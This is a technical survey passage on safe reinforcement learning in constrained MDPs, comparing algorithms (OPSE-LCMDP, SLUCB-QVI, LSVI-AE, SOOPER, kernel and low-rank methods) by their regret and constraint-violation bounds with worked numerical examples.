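Halving the interval is fast even though the estimated utility can be extremely sensitive to the dual variable Y. A change of ε in Y can change the estimate by up to about (KH)^H·ε, but the interval shrinks exponentially, so about 300 halvings are enough when H = 10 and K = 10⁸. The search also works when the estimated utility doesn't increase steadily with Y, because it still ends with two almost equal values of Y, one that fails the constraint check and one that passes. The policy that the agent runs therefore has a pessimistic utility barely above b and gives up little reward for unnecessary safety.

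### What zero violation costs

The regret of OPSE-LCMDP is at most

Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + √(d⁵H⁸K)/γ + d³H⁴/γ² ).

The first term is the regret bound for a linear MDP without a constraint. The second is larger by a factor of dH²/γ. The mixture argument contributes a factor of H/γ, because a policy can lose up to H in reward by moving towards π̄. The remaining factor of dH arises because the agent also has to learn the compensation by regression, and the regression targets are large.

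With d = H = 10 and γ = 1, the factor is 1,000. Since the average regret shrinks like 1/√K, guaranteeing the same average regret as the unconstrained bound takes a million times as many episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an average regret of 1 takes about 10⁷ episodes without the second term and 10¹³ with it. At one second per episode, 10¹³ episodes take more than 300,000 years. The last term allows for ten million episodes on π̄, or a billion if γ = 0.1.

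Some of this dependence on γ is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for bandits that contains 1/γ², so the last term must depend on γ. They left open whether the 1/γ in front of √K is necessary, but Zuo and Stradi's lower bound shows that it is when rewards are adversarial. The factor of a million in episodes is probably too pessimistic, however. In finite-state problems, requiring the final policy to meet the limit exactly multiplies the number of episodes by H²/γ², which is 100 here. This is a rough guide, because that result does not restrict the agent during learning.

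The margin of the supplied policy π̄ also matters. OPSE-LCMDP uses this margin as γ even if other policies are much safer, so starting from a policy with γ = 0.1 multiplies the √K term by ten. The finite-state algorithm of Zuo and Stradi avoids this by first learning a safer baseline without breaking the limit.

Kitamura and colleagues ran OPSE-LCMDP on several linear CMDPs. Its regret was sublinear and it never violated the constraint, whereas the Lagrange multiplier search of Ghosh and colleagues did violate it.

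### Which option to choose

| Algorithm | Main requirement | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price search | Running time exponential in H | Õ(√K) | Õ(√K) |
| APMPO | Slater condition for the faster rate | Õ(√K), else Õ(K^(3/4)) | Õ(√K), else Õ(K^(3/4)) |
| Adaptive FTRL, hard version | Full reward function visible after each episode | Õ(√K) | Õ(√K) |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Safe policy with known margin γ | Õ(√K/γ) | 0 |

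A small total overshoot is acceptable if the agent trains in a simulator, or if the harm from each violation is roughly proportional to its size, as with a fee for excess energy. Adaptive FTRL is then the best choice when the operator can write down the reward function, even if it changes from day to day. If the agent sees rewards only for the actions it takes, the price search is suitable, but in practice only with the larger steps that its proof does not cover. APMPO is preferable if the system has a margin and the reward must be good in each episode.

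If one bad policy could injure someone, total overshoot is the wrong measure. For d = H = 10 and K = 10⁸ episodes, √(d³H⁴K) is about 3 × 10⁷, so a bound of that size still permits 30 million episodes that each miss the threshold by 1. OPSE-LCMDP gives the right kind of guarantee here, provided that an existing controller can serve as π̄. Overstating γ mainly reduces reward, because the agent still runs only π̄ or policies that pass the test. The more serious risks are an unsafe controller and features that do not describe the environment exactly, since either one invalidates the safety guarantee.

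OPSE-LCMDP also handles only one constraint. With separate limits on energy and noise, the weight on the constraint would become a pair of numbers, which can't be found by repeatedly halving an interval. Every episode must also start in the same state. A random start from a fixed distribution can be treated as an extra first step, but the limit then holds only on average over the starting states. A robot that sometimes starts at the bottom of a steep hill could exceed its energy budget every time it does.

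## Meeting the constraint at every step with known safe actions

OPSE-LCMDP keeps the expected total for each episode within the limit, but the robot could still overload its motor on one steep kerb and compensate on flat ground. A per-step constraint prevents this because every action has to meet it.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a limit on the cost of each action in a linear MDP. Each action has a cost c_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), ω_h⟩, and the agent may take the action only if its cost is at most τ. The agent knows the features φ and the threshold τ but not the vector ω_h. After each action it sees the cost plus random noise. If the noise is measurement error, the limit applies to the actual cost each time, but if the cost itself varies randomly, the limit applies only to its average.

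If the agent knew ω_h, it could remove every action whose cost exceeds τ, leaving an ordinary MDP in which the available actions depend on the state. The best policy takes the allowed action with the highest value in each state, so it needs neither a dual variable nor randomization. The difficulty is learning which actions are allowed without trying any that are not.

### Certifying actions

Amani and colleagues assume that the agent knows one safe action a₀(s) in every state and the cost of that action, which is below τ. The safety gap m is the difference between τ and this cost.

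Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the robot's safe action is to crawl forward at a cost of 0.2, and ω_h has length at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the costs of two actions differ by at most the distance between their feature vectors times the length of ω_h. Every action whose features are within 0.3 of the crawl's therefore has a cost of at most 0.5, and the robot can take it in the first episode, before it has any data. The usual assumption for linear MDPs allows ω_h a length of up to √d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the safe distance falls from 0.3 to about 0.095.

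SLUCB-QVI, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, uses data to enlarge this region. It splits each feature vector into a part parallel to the features of a₀(s) and a part perpendicular to them. The cost of the parallel part follows from the known cost of a₀(s). The algorithm estimates the cost of the perpendicular part by ridge regression and allows the action only if the two costs plus a confidence width total at most τ. With high probability, every action it allows is safe. The safe action a₀(s) always passes because its perpendicular part is zero.

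Suppose the cost rises by 0.5 per unit of distance in some perpendicular direction, so the true limit lies at distance 0.6. The robot keeps testing the action at distance 0.3, with λ = 1 and a width parameter β = 3. On average, it can certify actions up to distance 0.37 after 1,000 tests, 0.50 after 10,000 and 0.56 after 100,000. It learns faster if it moves outwards as the certified region grows, because testing actions further away gives a more precise estimate of the slope.

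If the agent does not know the cost of a₀(s), it can first play the action repeatedly to estimate the gap. Amani and colleagues show that this takes between 16·log K/m² and 64·log K/m² plays, or roughly 1,600 to 6,500 for m = 0.3 and K = 10,000. The agent needs this many plays for each state and step, so a robot that never sees the same state twice cannot use this method.

### Why a smaller action set needs a larger bonus

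Early in learning, the agent may not yet be able to certify that the best action is safe, and it might never collect the data it needs to do so. Kitamura and colleagues solved this problem for constraints on whole episodes by comparing the agent's policy with a mixture of the best policy and a safe one. When the constraint applies at every step, the argument instead mixes the best action with a known safe action.

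Let w be the confidence width of the best action's cost. The agent knows the safe action's cost exactly, which simplifies the earlier calculation. The action whose features lie a fraction α = m/(m + 2w) of the way from the safe action to the best one passes the test. Because values are linear in the features and rewards are never negative, this blended action's value is at most (1 − α)H below the best action's. An extra bonus of 2H/m times the blended action's own confidence width, αw, equals this bound and so covers the loss.

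With H = 10, m = 0.3 and w = 0.15, α is 1/2. The blend can lose up to 5 units of reward, and the extra bonus is (20/0.3) × 0.075 = 5.

SLUCB-QVI multiplies its whole optimism bonus by κ = 2H/m + 1, where m is the smallest gap in any state at any step. Amani and colleagues state a regret of Õ(κ√(d³H³T)), which is κ times the rate for an unconstrained linear MDP. In the recurring example with d = H = 10, and constants and logarithms set to one, the unconstrained bound guarantees an average regret of at most 1 per episode after 10 million episodes. With m = 0.3, κ is about 68, and the same guarantee takes 46 billion episodes.

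In simulations with d = 5, H = 3 and 10,000 episodes, SLUCB-QVI never exceeded the limit. Amani and colleagues compared it with an unconstrained algorithm that maximised reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. That algorithm exceeded the limit, and raising the multiple reduced both its violations and its reward.

### When actions cannot be blended

Kitamura and colleagues can mix two policies by tossing a coin. Under a per-step limit, a coin toss between an action with cost 0.2 and one with cost 0.8 overloads the motor half the time, so the mixture must itself be an available action. Amani and colleagues therefore assume star-convexity, meaning that for every available action, each point on the line segment between its features and those of a₀(s) is also the feature vector of an available action. A motor current that the robot can reduce continuously satisfies this if the features change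 in proportion to the current.

Without some such assumption, learning can fail completely. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent knows that the (1, 0) action is safe. The other earns more and costs 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5. Playing the known action reveals nothing about the second feature, so the agent cannot tell a cost of 0.4 from a cost of 0.9. It has to play the known action forever, and its regret grows in proportion to K. (Amani and colleagues give this example with a threshold of 2, which a cost between 0 and 1 can never exceed. The example needs a lower threshold to work.)

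They also present a randomised algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, that needs no star-convexity because it limits only the average cost over the policy's coin tosses at each step. It would allow the toss between 0.2 and 0.8. Limiting only the average is harmless when the cost is itself a probability, as in their test on a simulated frozen lake, where the cost of a move is the probability of slipping into a hole. An even toss between moves with risks of 0% and 20% is as dangerous as one move with a risk of 10%.

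### An error in the regret proof, and its repair

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the regret proof of Amani and colleagues. The proof takes its covering number from the unconstrained analysis of Jin and colleagues, where the value of a state is the maximum of Q over a fixed set of actions. In SLUCB-QVI, the set of allowed actions depends on the data. Two almost equal estimates of ω_h can allow different actions, so the two maxima can be far apart even if Q is the same. The error does not affect the guarantee of zero violations, which depends only on the cost regression.

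Roknilamouki and colleagues repair the proof with what they call objective-constraint decomposition. To compare two value functions V₁ and V₂, they introduce a third, V₃, which takes its Q from V₁ and its allowed actions from V₂. V₂ and V₃ maximise over the same actions, so the old argument applies to them. V₁ and V₃ have the same Q but different allowed actions. By star-convexity, if V₁ allows an action, V₃ allows some action at least a fraction m/(m + Δ) of the way from a₀(s) to it, where Δ measures the distance between the two sets of constraint parameters. As Δ shrinks, the two actions become almost identical, and so do the values.

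A smaller gap m requires a finer approximation, which adds log(1/m) to the logarithm inside the reward bonus. With d = 10, K = 10⁸, m = 0.3 and a failure probability of 5%, this widens the bonus by about 2.5%.

Their version of the algorithm also has a better bound. SLUCB-QVI applies the factor 2H/m to a bonus wide enough for errors in the value estimates, which is of order dH. Only the uncertainty about the cost shrinks the allowed set, however, and its width is of order √d. Roknilamouki and colleagues apply the factor to that width alone, and their explicit regret bound works out as

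Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + dH²√K/m ).

(Their abstract gives a coarser form, in which 1/m multiplies the whole bound.) In the example, 46 billion episodes become 42 million.

### Gaps between the safe actions

A car joining a road in front of oncoming traffic can wait, or accelerate hard and merge ahead of the other cars. Anything in between causes a collision, so the available actions form two separate groups, and star-convexity fails. Roknilamouki and colleagues give a small example in which the covering number then grows with the number of states. The actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, Q equals the action, and the constraint in state s is γ′·s·a ≤ τ, with γ′ unknown. As γ′ increases past 3τ/(2s), the best allowed action in state s drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The drop happens at a different γ′ in each state, so any accurate approximation needs at least as many functions as there are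 states. In this example, a large finite state space is tolerable because only the logarithm of this number enters the bonus. With infinitely many states, no finite approximation exists.

Their algorithm for such problems, NCS-LSVI, replaces star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption. First, every feature vector that the model permits within some distance ε of the safe action's features must belong to an available action. Second, any action whose cost lies within ι of the threshold must allow a slight reduction towards the safe action. The available actions may have gaps between these two zones.

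The agent spends its first K′ episodes on random actions at distance exactly ε from the known safe action. These are safe by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, since the assumption requires ε to be less than m/√d. After this phase, the agent's estimate of ω_h is accurate enough that small changes in it can affect only actions close to the threshold, and these have nearby actions that can replace them. The rest of the proof works as in the star-convex case.

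The first phase can be very long, because the theorem requires K′ to be at least about 32d·β_c²/(ε²ι²), where β_c is the width parameter for costs. For d = H = 10, ε = 0.05, ι = 0.1, cost noise of 0.1 and a run of a billion episodes, that is about 300 million episodes. In a driving simulation, Roknilamouki and colleagues found sublinear regret with K′ = 2,000. The constraint was to stay in the lane, and the agent never violated it. A separate trained module removed actions that would cause a collision.

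### When a state itself can be unsafe

If every state has a safe action, the agent can check each step separately. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, the cost also depends on the next state. An action is unsafe if any next state it can lead to puts the cost over the limit, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe. The steep ramp that overloads the motor is such a state, so the robot has to avoid it a step in advance.

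The LSVI-NEW algorithm plans backwards from the last step. It keeps an action only if, for every possible next state, the pessimistic cost is within the limit and the algorithm has already certified that state for the following step. Uncertainty at a later step can keep the agent from taking the best first action, so the algorithm also adds bonuses for uncertainty at other steps of the episode.

Shi and colleagues use a linear mixture model because, they argue, any state in a linear MDP can eventually be reached from any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. This is true of the depot example if every route has some chance of ending at every depot, because every action can then lead to every possible order. It is not true of all linear MDPs, since a finite tabular MDP is also linear and can contain states that the agent never reaches.

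LSVI-NEW needs three further pieces of knowledge or structure:

- **Possible next states.** The agent must know which states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. If it wrongly includes an unsafe state, it may reject the best action forever; if it misses one, it may end up there.
- **A safe plan.** The agent must know a policy that is safe in every state it can reach, and the cost of one transition per step. This is less than a safe action for every state.
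- **Smoothness.** Besides star-convexity, the theorem requires that small differences between actions do not grow at later steps. Two nearly identical turns that lead into different streets violate this.

The regret is Õ(√(d³H⁶K)/Δ_c), where Δ_c is the margin of the known plan minus the most that the cost of one action can vary between its next states. If the margin is 0.3 and the cost can vary by 0.3, Δ_c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm has regret at least of order H/Δ_c² once K is large enough, so some dependence on the margin is unavoidable.

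### Learning without a known safe action

Roknilamouki and colleagues cite a theorem by Shi and colleagues that sublinear regret without violations requires a known safe action in every state. The basic reason is that the agent has to act in the first episode. If a robot has two buttons, one of which overloads the motor, and has no way to tell them apart, any rule for its first press will break the limit with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two possible environments.

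Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, accept some violations and bound their total. They assume that every state has a safe action, but the agent does not know which one it is. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, takes the action that maximises

Q(s,a) − Z · max{ 0, ĉ(s,a) − τ },

where ĉ is an optimistic estimate of the cost, with the confidence width subtracted. The penalty Z is at least k − 1 in episode k and never falls. Early on, the agent tries doubtful actions freely, and later even a small estimated excess rules an action out.

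The best safe action has no estimated excess, because ĉ is at most the true cost. The agent prefers its chosen action to that one, so Z times the chosen action's estimated excess is at most the difference between their Q values, which is at most H. The estimated excess is therefore at most about H/k in episode k, which adds up to about H²·log K over all steps and episodes. The rest of the violation comes from errors in ĉ. Wei and colleagues state this part as Õ(H√(dK)), but for each step their proof multiplies a confidence width of order √d by √(dK), which gives dH√K in total. They also prove that any algorithm has a violation of at least order √(HK) in some environments, so the √K growth cannot be improved.

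The regret bound, Õ(√(d³H⁴K)), rests on a weaker argument. The value that LSVI-AE stores for a state is the Q of the chosen action, without the penalty. A tiny change in Z or ĉ can switch the chosen action and make this value jump, as with the greedy policy at a fixed Lagrange multiplier. The paper's covering argument assumes that the features of the two chosen actions are always close, which is false when the choice switches. Storing the penalised score instead would probably fix this. That score is a maximum over all actions, so it changes gradually, and it is still at least as high as the value of the best safe policy.

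For finite state spaces, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) allows unsafe states as well. Its algorithm, SUCBVI, starts by treating all actions as safe and records which next states it observes. It works backwards from the states it estimates to be unsafe to find those from which avoiding them is not guaranteed. The total violation is Õ(√(ST) + S²AH²). If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the bound does not grow with T, apart from logarithms, because such states are soon identified.

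| Algorithm | What the agent must know in advance | Can states be unsafe? | Total excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI, NCS-LSVI | A safe action in every state, and its cost | No | 0 |
| LSVI-NEW | A safe plan, and each action's possible next states | Yes | 0 |
| LSVI-AE | No safe action | No | Õ(√K) |
| SUCBVI (finite states) | No safe action | Yes | Õ(√K), or Õ(1) with a fixed excess |

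### When does anyone know a safe action for every state?

The assumption is most plausible when the agent can do nothing without incurring any constraint cost. A bidding program can always decline to bid, and a robot on level ground can switch off its motor. When the constraint limits spending, power or the release of private data, the safe action is obvious and its constraint cost is exactly zero.

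Amani and colleagues defend the assumption more broadly by pointing to a company's current strategy as a source of safe actions. But that strategy has a safety record only in the states it visits, which is little evidence that it would be safe in the other states a learning agent reaches. The company's knowledge is closer to the safe plan of LSVI-NEW or the safe policy of OPSE-LCMDP, which only has to be safe from the start state onwards.

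When the danger is physical, the assumption that every state has a known safe action is often false. A car that approaches a wall too fast has no safe action, and stopping on a motorway is dangerous. The designer can try to exclude such states in advance, for instance with a speed limit that always leaves room to brake, but that means solving much of the safety problem before learning starts. Deep learning makes this harder, because the features used to certify neighbouring actions as safe change during training.

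Even if every state has a safe action, the guarantee depends on the state where the safe action has the smallest margin. If the robot's crawl has a margin of 0.3 on level ground but only 0.01 on the steepest hill, the sharper bound of Roknilamouki and colleagues rises from 42 million episodes to about 11 billion. The bound uses the hill's margin even if the robot almost never goes there.

LSVI-AE avoids all these questions, but it bounds only the total overshoot, so like other algorithms of that kind it suits systems that can tolerate many small violations. For d = H = 10 and K = 10⁸, dH√K is one million, and a bound of that size would allow ten million actions that each exceed the limit by 0.1.

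## Kernel, low-rank and general function classes

All the linear methods require the designer to specify d features before the agent acts. If these features omit something that matters, the confidence intervals are wrong, and so are the safety tests built on them. A designer who cannot specify the features can instead supply a kernel that measures similarity between state-action pairs, a class of candidate value functions, or a class of candidate feature maps from which the agent chooses. Each option requires less knowledge than a correct list of features but comes with weaker guarantees.

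### From a feature list to a kernel

A kernel k(z,z′) measures how similar two state-action pairs z and z′ are. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖z−z′‖²/(2ℓ²)), is 1 when the pairs coincide, 0.61 when they are one length scale ℓ apart and 0.01 at three length scales. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k contains all weighted sums f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z,zᵢ) and their limits. The size of such a sum is its norm, ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ,zⱼ), which limits how fast f can change:

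|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( k(z,z) + k(z′,z′) − 2k(z,z′) ).

Suppose the formula for how the delivery robot's motor load depends on the slope is unknown, but the function has norm at most 1 in the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel. The loads on two slopes half a length scale apart differ by at most about 0.48, so a measurement on one slope is informative about the other. The RKHS setting includes the linear case, because if k(z,z′) = ⟨φ(z),φ(z′)⟩, the RKHS consists of the functions that are linear in φ. For the squared exponential kernel, φ has infinitely many entries, so a bound that contains the dimension d of φ is useless.

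Ridge regression still works, because its predictions depend on the features only through inner products, which the kernel supplies. After n observations with noise variance λ, the squared uncertainty at z is

σₙ²(z) = k(z,z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Gₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(z),

where kₙ(z) lists the kernel values between z and the past points, and Gₙ lists those among the past points. This is also the variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and many papers use that name. For a linear kernel it equals λ·φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, the quantity behind the optimism bonus.

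In kernel bounds, information gain replaces the feature dimension d. It is the largest value of ½·log det(I + G/λ) over all choices of K points, where G is the kernel matrix of those points. It is written Γ_K here because γ is the Slater constant. Information gain measures how much there is to learn. With λ = 1, three measurements at the same point give ½·log 4 = 0.69, and three at points far apart give ½·log 8 = 1.04. With the same λ and d-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, Γ_K is at most (d/2)·log(1 + K/d), which is proportional to d up to a logarithmic factor.

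Both steps of the linear proof carry over. The log-determinant equals the sum of log(1 + σ²/λ) over the points in the order the agent visits them, so for λ = 1 and a kernel of at most 1 the squared uncertainties add up to at most 4Γ_K. The width of the confidence interval becomes

β = B + √( 2(Γ_K + 1 + log(1/δ)) ),

where B is a known bound on the norm and δ is the failure probability. The bonuses therefore total about Γ_K·√K, where the linear bandit has d√K.

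The growth rate of Γ_K depends on the kernel and the number D of input coordinates. Γ_K grows like (log K)^(D+1) for the squared exponential kernel and like K^(D/(2ν+D)) for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions and has a smoothness parameter ν. The bound can therefore be uninformative for rough functions of many inputs, even though it doesn't contain a feature dimension.

### What kernel methods guarantee under constraints

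For single-step problems, *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (2022) assumes that the reward and constraint functions each lie in an RKHS and proves sublinear bounds on both regret and violation. It measures violation as a signed sum, so rounds that satisfy the constraint with slack can offset rounds that violate it.

When an episode has several steps, the agent must also learn the transitions. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *On Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, bounded regret when the mean reward and mean transition functions lie in an RKHS. *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds* (2023) assumes that the reward and the probability of each next state, as functions of the state-action pair z, have RKHS norm at most 1. For every value function, the reward plus the expected next value therefore has norm at most H + 1, where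 H is the episode length. This is the kernel counterpart of the main property of a linear MDP. Neither paper includes constraints.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) keeps the constraint but simplifies the dynamics. The agent must stay in safe states, and it knows the deterministic transitions but not which states are safe. It starts in a region known to be safe and expands it using a Gaussian process model of the safety function. A new state must be reachable from the safe region and allow a return to it, so a Mars rover would avoid a crater with a safe floor but unsafe walls. After expanding the region, the agent maximises reward within it.

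Wei and colleagues allow unknown transitions but keep them linear in known features, and use a kernel only for the per-step cost. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, has a total excess of order HΓ_K·√K and does not require a known safe action. For a linear kernel, this is dH√K up to logarithmic factors, which matches the corrected linear bound in the previous section. The regret proof has the same gap as before.

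*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that covers unknown kernel dynamics, a constraint and cumulative regret together. The next state is f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise, where f lies in an RKHS. The agent starts with a cautious policy π̄ that is safe under every model it initially considers plausible. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following π̄. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent switches to π̄.

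For the robot with a budget of 12 units, suppose it has used 5 on the main road, and the next move followed by the side streets would use at most 6 more. It carries on. A little later it has used 7 and the estimate is 5.5, so it turns off. SOOPER learns in simulated episodes that end at the switch and pay a pessimistic estimate of what π̄ would still earn. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, with no dual variable, and the agent learns to avoid the switch where it safely can. With high probability

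Regret(K) = O( Γ^(7/2) · √K ),

and the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Here Γ is the information gain after about K·log K observations.

This guarantee is strong in form, but its rate is weak. Even for a linear kernel with ten features, and with the hidden constants set to one, Γ^(7/2)·√K falls below K only after about 9 × 10¹⁵ episodes. For a Matérn kernel, the bound is sublinear only if ν exceeds 3D. For a robot model with three inputs (position, speed and throttle), ν would have to be above 9, while common choices are 3/2 and 5/2.

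Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst case over all plausible models by a finite sample. Their algorithm SBSRL draws M dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and runs only policies that meet a slightly stricter limit under every one of them. If one sample lies within ζ of the truth everywhere, the real system is safe too. A sufficient number of samples is

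M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) ),

where d_x is the number of state coordinates and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and φ(ζ) = 5, a state with two coordinates needs 3.6 million sampled models and one with four needs 4 trillion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer suffice in practice.

SBSRL also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain situations, and it stops when no safe policy can, after roughly Γ³/ε² episodes. The final policy is within ε of the best one that the agent can reach through a continuous path of safe policies. For example, a car that can safely wait or accelerate hard, but do nothing in between, may never get from one behaviour to the other. The near-optimality guarantee covers only the final policy, as it does for *ActSafe* (2024), an earlier method that explores first and optimises reward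 afterwards.

The norm bound B is the most worrying assumption in all of these methods, because a function can have a narrow spike between any two data points. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) shows that setting B too low can lead to unsafe experiments and setting it too high can stop exploration early, so it estimates the norm from data instead. SOOPER also needs known Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change. There appears to be no kernel version of soft-max value iteration that achieves √K-type bounds on regret and violation without a safe policy to start from.

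### General function classes

A designer may have only a class F of candidate value functions, such as all functions that a formula with adjustable parameters can express. Learning is then possible if data about some situations eventually determines the values in all others.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how long this can take. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) defines a pair (s,a) as ε-dependent on earlier pairs if any two functions in F whose squared differences on the earlier pairs sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at (s,a). Otherwise, the pair is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of those before it. A variant in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares each function only with the true one and is never larger than the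 standard eluder dimension.

Suppose the robot's energy use is θx, where the slope x and the unknown number θ are both between 0 and 1. A new slope is independent of the earlier ones only if x² exceeds the sum of their squares. At ε = 0.1 the eluder dimension is eight, because the longest sequence of independent slopes has values just above 0.1, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.8. A lock with 10,000 codes, exactly one of which works, has eluder dimension 9,999, because each failed code rules out only itself.

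F must also be complete, meaning that for every candidate at step h + 1, its backup (the reward plus the expected value of the best next action) is a candidate at step h. F can contain the true value function without being complete. Suppose state p leads to x and state q leads to y, with all rewards zero. Candidates at the second step have the form w at x and 2w at y, and candidates at the first step must give p and q the same value. The true values are zero and belong to the class. For w = 1, however, the backup is 1 at p and 2 at q, which no candidate matches, and regression with equal amounts of data from p and q returns 1.5 for both. Enlarging F can break completeness, because the backup of every added function must also be in the class.

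Constraints make this condition stricter. F must be closed under the backups of every policy that the algorithm might use, for utility as well as reward, because the utility estimate must describe the policy that the agent follows. A linear MDP satisfies this condition automatically.

The Bellman-eluder dimension, which *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) defines in detail, applies the same idea to Bellman residuals instead of values. The Bellman residual of a candidate value function is its value minus its Bellman backup, so the true value function has zero residual everywhere. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of distributions over state-action pairs in which the average residuals on the earlier distributions do not determine the average on the next to within the tolerance.

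This dimension can be much smaller than the eluder dimension, as in the example with three depots. Suppose there are a million possible orders and F contains every table of values for them, so the eluder dimension is at least a million. Whatever the robot did before, its next order comes from a mixture of the three depots' distributions. When the robot takes the actions a candidate recommends, the candidate's average residual under that mixture is a weighted average of three numbers, one per depot, so this dimension is 3 up to a logarithm.

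Without constraints, regret bounds exist for complete function classes with a small Bellman-eluder dimension. No theorem appears to bound both regret and violation over such classes for an unknown CMDP. Even the unconstrained algorithms search the class for its most optimistic plausible member, and no efficient general method for this search is known.

### Explore once, then plan for any limit

Joint bounds on regret and violation are unnecessary when a designer needs only a good final policy. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) reduces the constrained problem to reward-free learning. The agent first explores without any reward, going where its model is uncertain, until it has enough data to plan for every reward function in a given class. It then combines its reward and utilities into one vector of returns and looks for a policy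 whose expected vector lies in a target set.

The search works with a weight vector θ:

1. A planner computes a near-optimal policy for the weighted sum of returns under the current θ, from the stored data.
2. The agent runs this policy for one episode and records the returns.
3. The weights shift towards the returns that fall short of the target set.

The output is a mixture that runs one of these policies, chosen at random, in each episode. For the robot, the target could be at least 8 parcels and 8 saved units. The planner returns the main road or the side streets depending on the weights, and the mixture approaches an even split between the two. To find the highest feasible reward, the method repeats the search about log(1/ε) times with different parcel targets. The target can be any convex set, so several limits can apply at once.

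Apart from the reward-free exploration, each search takes about H²/ε² episodes, up to logarithms. For linear MDPs the total is

Õ( d³H⁶/ε² ),

and the number of constraints enters only through a logarithm. With d = H = 10 and ε = 1 this gives a billion episodes, 100 times as many as the corresponding formula for soft-max value iteration. In return, the exploration data are reusable. If the energy limit changes, a new search takes only about 100 further episodes per parcel target.

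The agent ignores the constraint while it explores, so the method suits a simulator but not a robot on a street. Miryoosefi and Jin note that they cannot give a regret guarantee. The method calls the planner once for every weight vector, and in a linear MDP each call is a backward pass of regressions. The reduction holds for any class that has a reward-free algorithm and a planner, but Miryoosefi and Jin supply these only for tabular and linear models.

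### Learning the features

A low-rank CMDP is a linear MDP with a constraint in which both the features φ and the measures μ over next states are unknown. The designer supplies a finite class Φ of candidate feature maps, one of which must be exactly right. In the depot example, Φ could contain 1,000 guesses at which route ends where. The bounds depend on the size of Φ only through its logarithm, which is about 6.9 in this example.

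*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies infinite-horizon problems with discounted rewards, scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. The algorithm fits the pair (φ, μ) to the observed transitions by maximum likelihood, plans optimistically in the resulting model and updates a capped dual variable. The theorem assumes access to three subroutines, called oracles: an exact maximum-likelihood fit over the class, an exact planner, and a sampler for the states that a policy visits. The sampler works by resetting the environment and running the policy for a random number of steps.

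The algorithm also needs random actions, because features that fit only the actions the current policy prefers may be wrong for the others. Regret and signed violation are of order √K if one counts only the planned policies and data collection uses entirely random actions. For policies that mix in random actions with probability k^(−1/4) in episode k, both are of order K^(3/4).

The main theorem bounds the regret by Õ( A·b̄·d²·√K / (γ(1 − discount factor)²) ) and the violation by the same expression without the 1/γ. The summary table omits b̄, the cap on the bonus, but the theorem's parameter choices force b̄ to be at least √(d × discount factor), so the dependence on d is closer to d^2.5. A version for hard violation searches over the dual variable, as Ghosh and colleagues do, and tests a pessimistic utility estimate. Its planned policies have hard violation of order √K and regret of order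 K^(3/4), and both rise to order K^(7/8) for the policies with random actions. This version also requires the best action's score to exceed the others by a positive gap.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* gives a result for fixed-length episodes. Its algorithm, MFRLC, does not model μ, which would be a probability distribution over images if the states were camera images. Instead, it relies on the expected value of any function V at the next state being linear in the right features. For each candidate φ, it searches for the V that φ predicts worst, and it keeps the φ with the smallest worst-case error. Even the right features give a large error when V varies a lot across next states, so MFRLC subtracts the smallest error that any candidate achieves on a second, independent dataset. The theorem assumes an oracle that solves this min-max problem.

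With high probability, regret and signed violation are both at most

Õ( H³d²A^(3/2)·K^(3/4) / γ ).

The squared error of the learned features shrinks only like d²/√k. Its square root enters the value estimates, so the error scales as k^(−1/4) per round and K^(3/4) in total. The violation bound is valid but looser than necessary. Its proof sets the dual variable to its cap of 2H/γ and then divides by that cap, as OPDOP's proof does. Carrying out the division removes a factor of H/γ and leaves H²d²A^(3/2)·K^(3/4).

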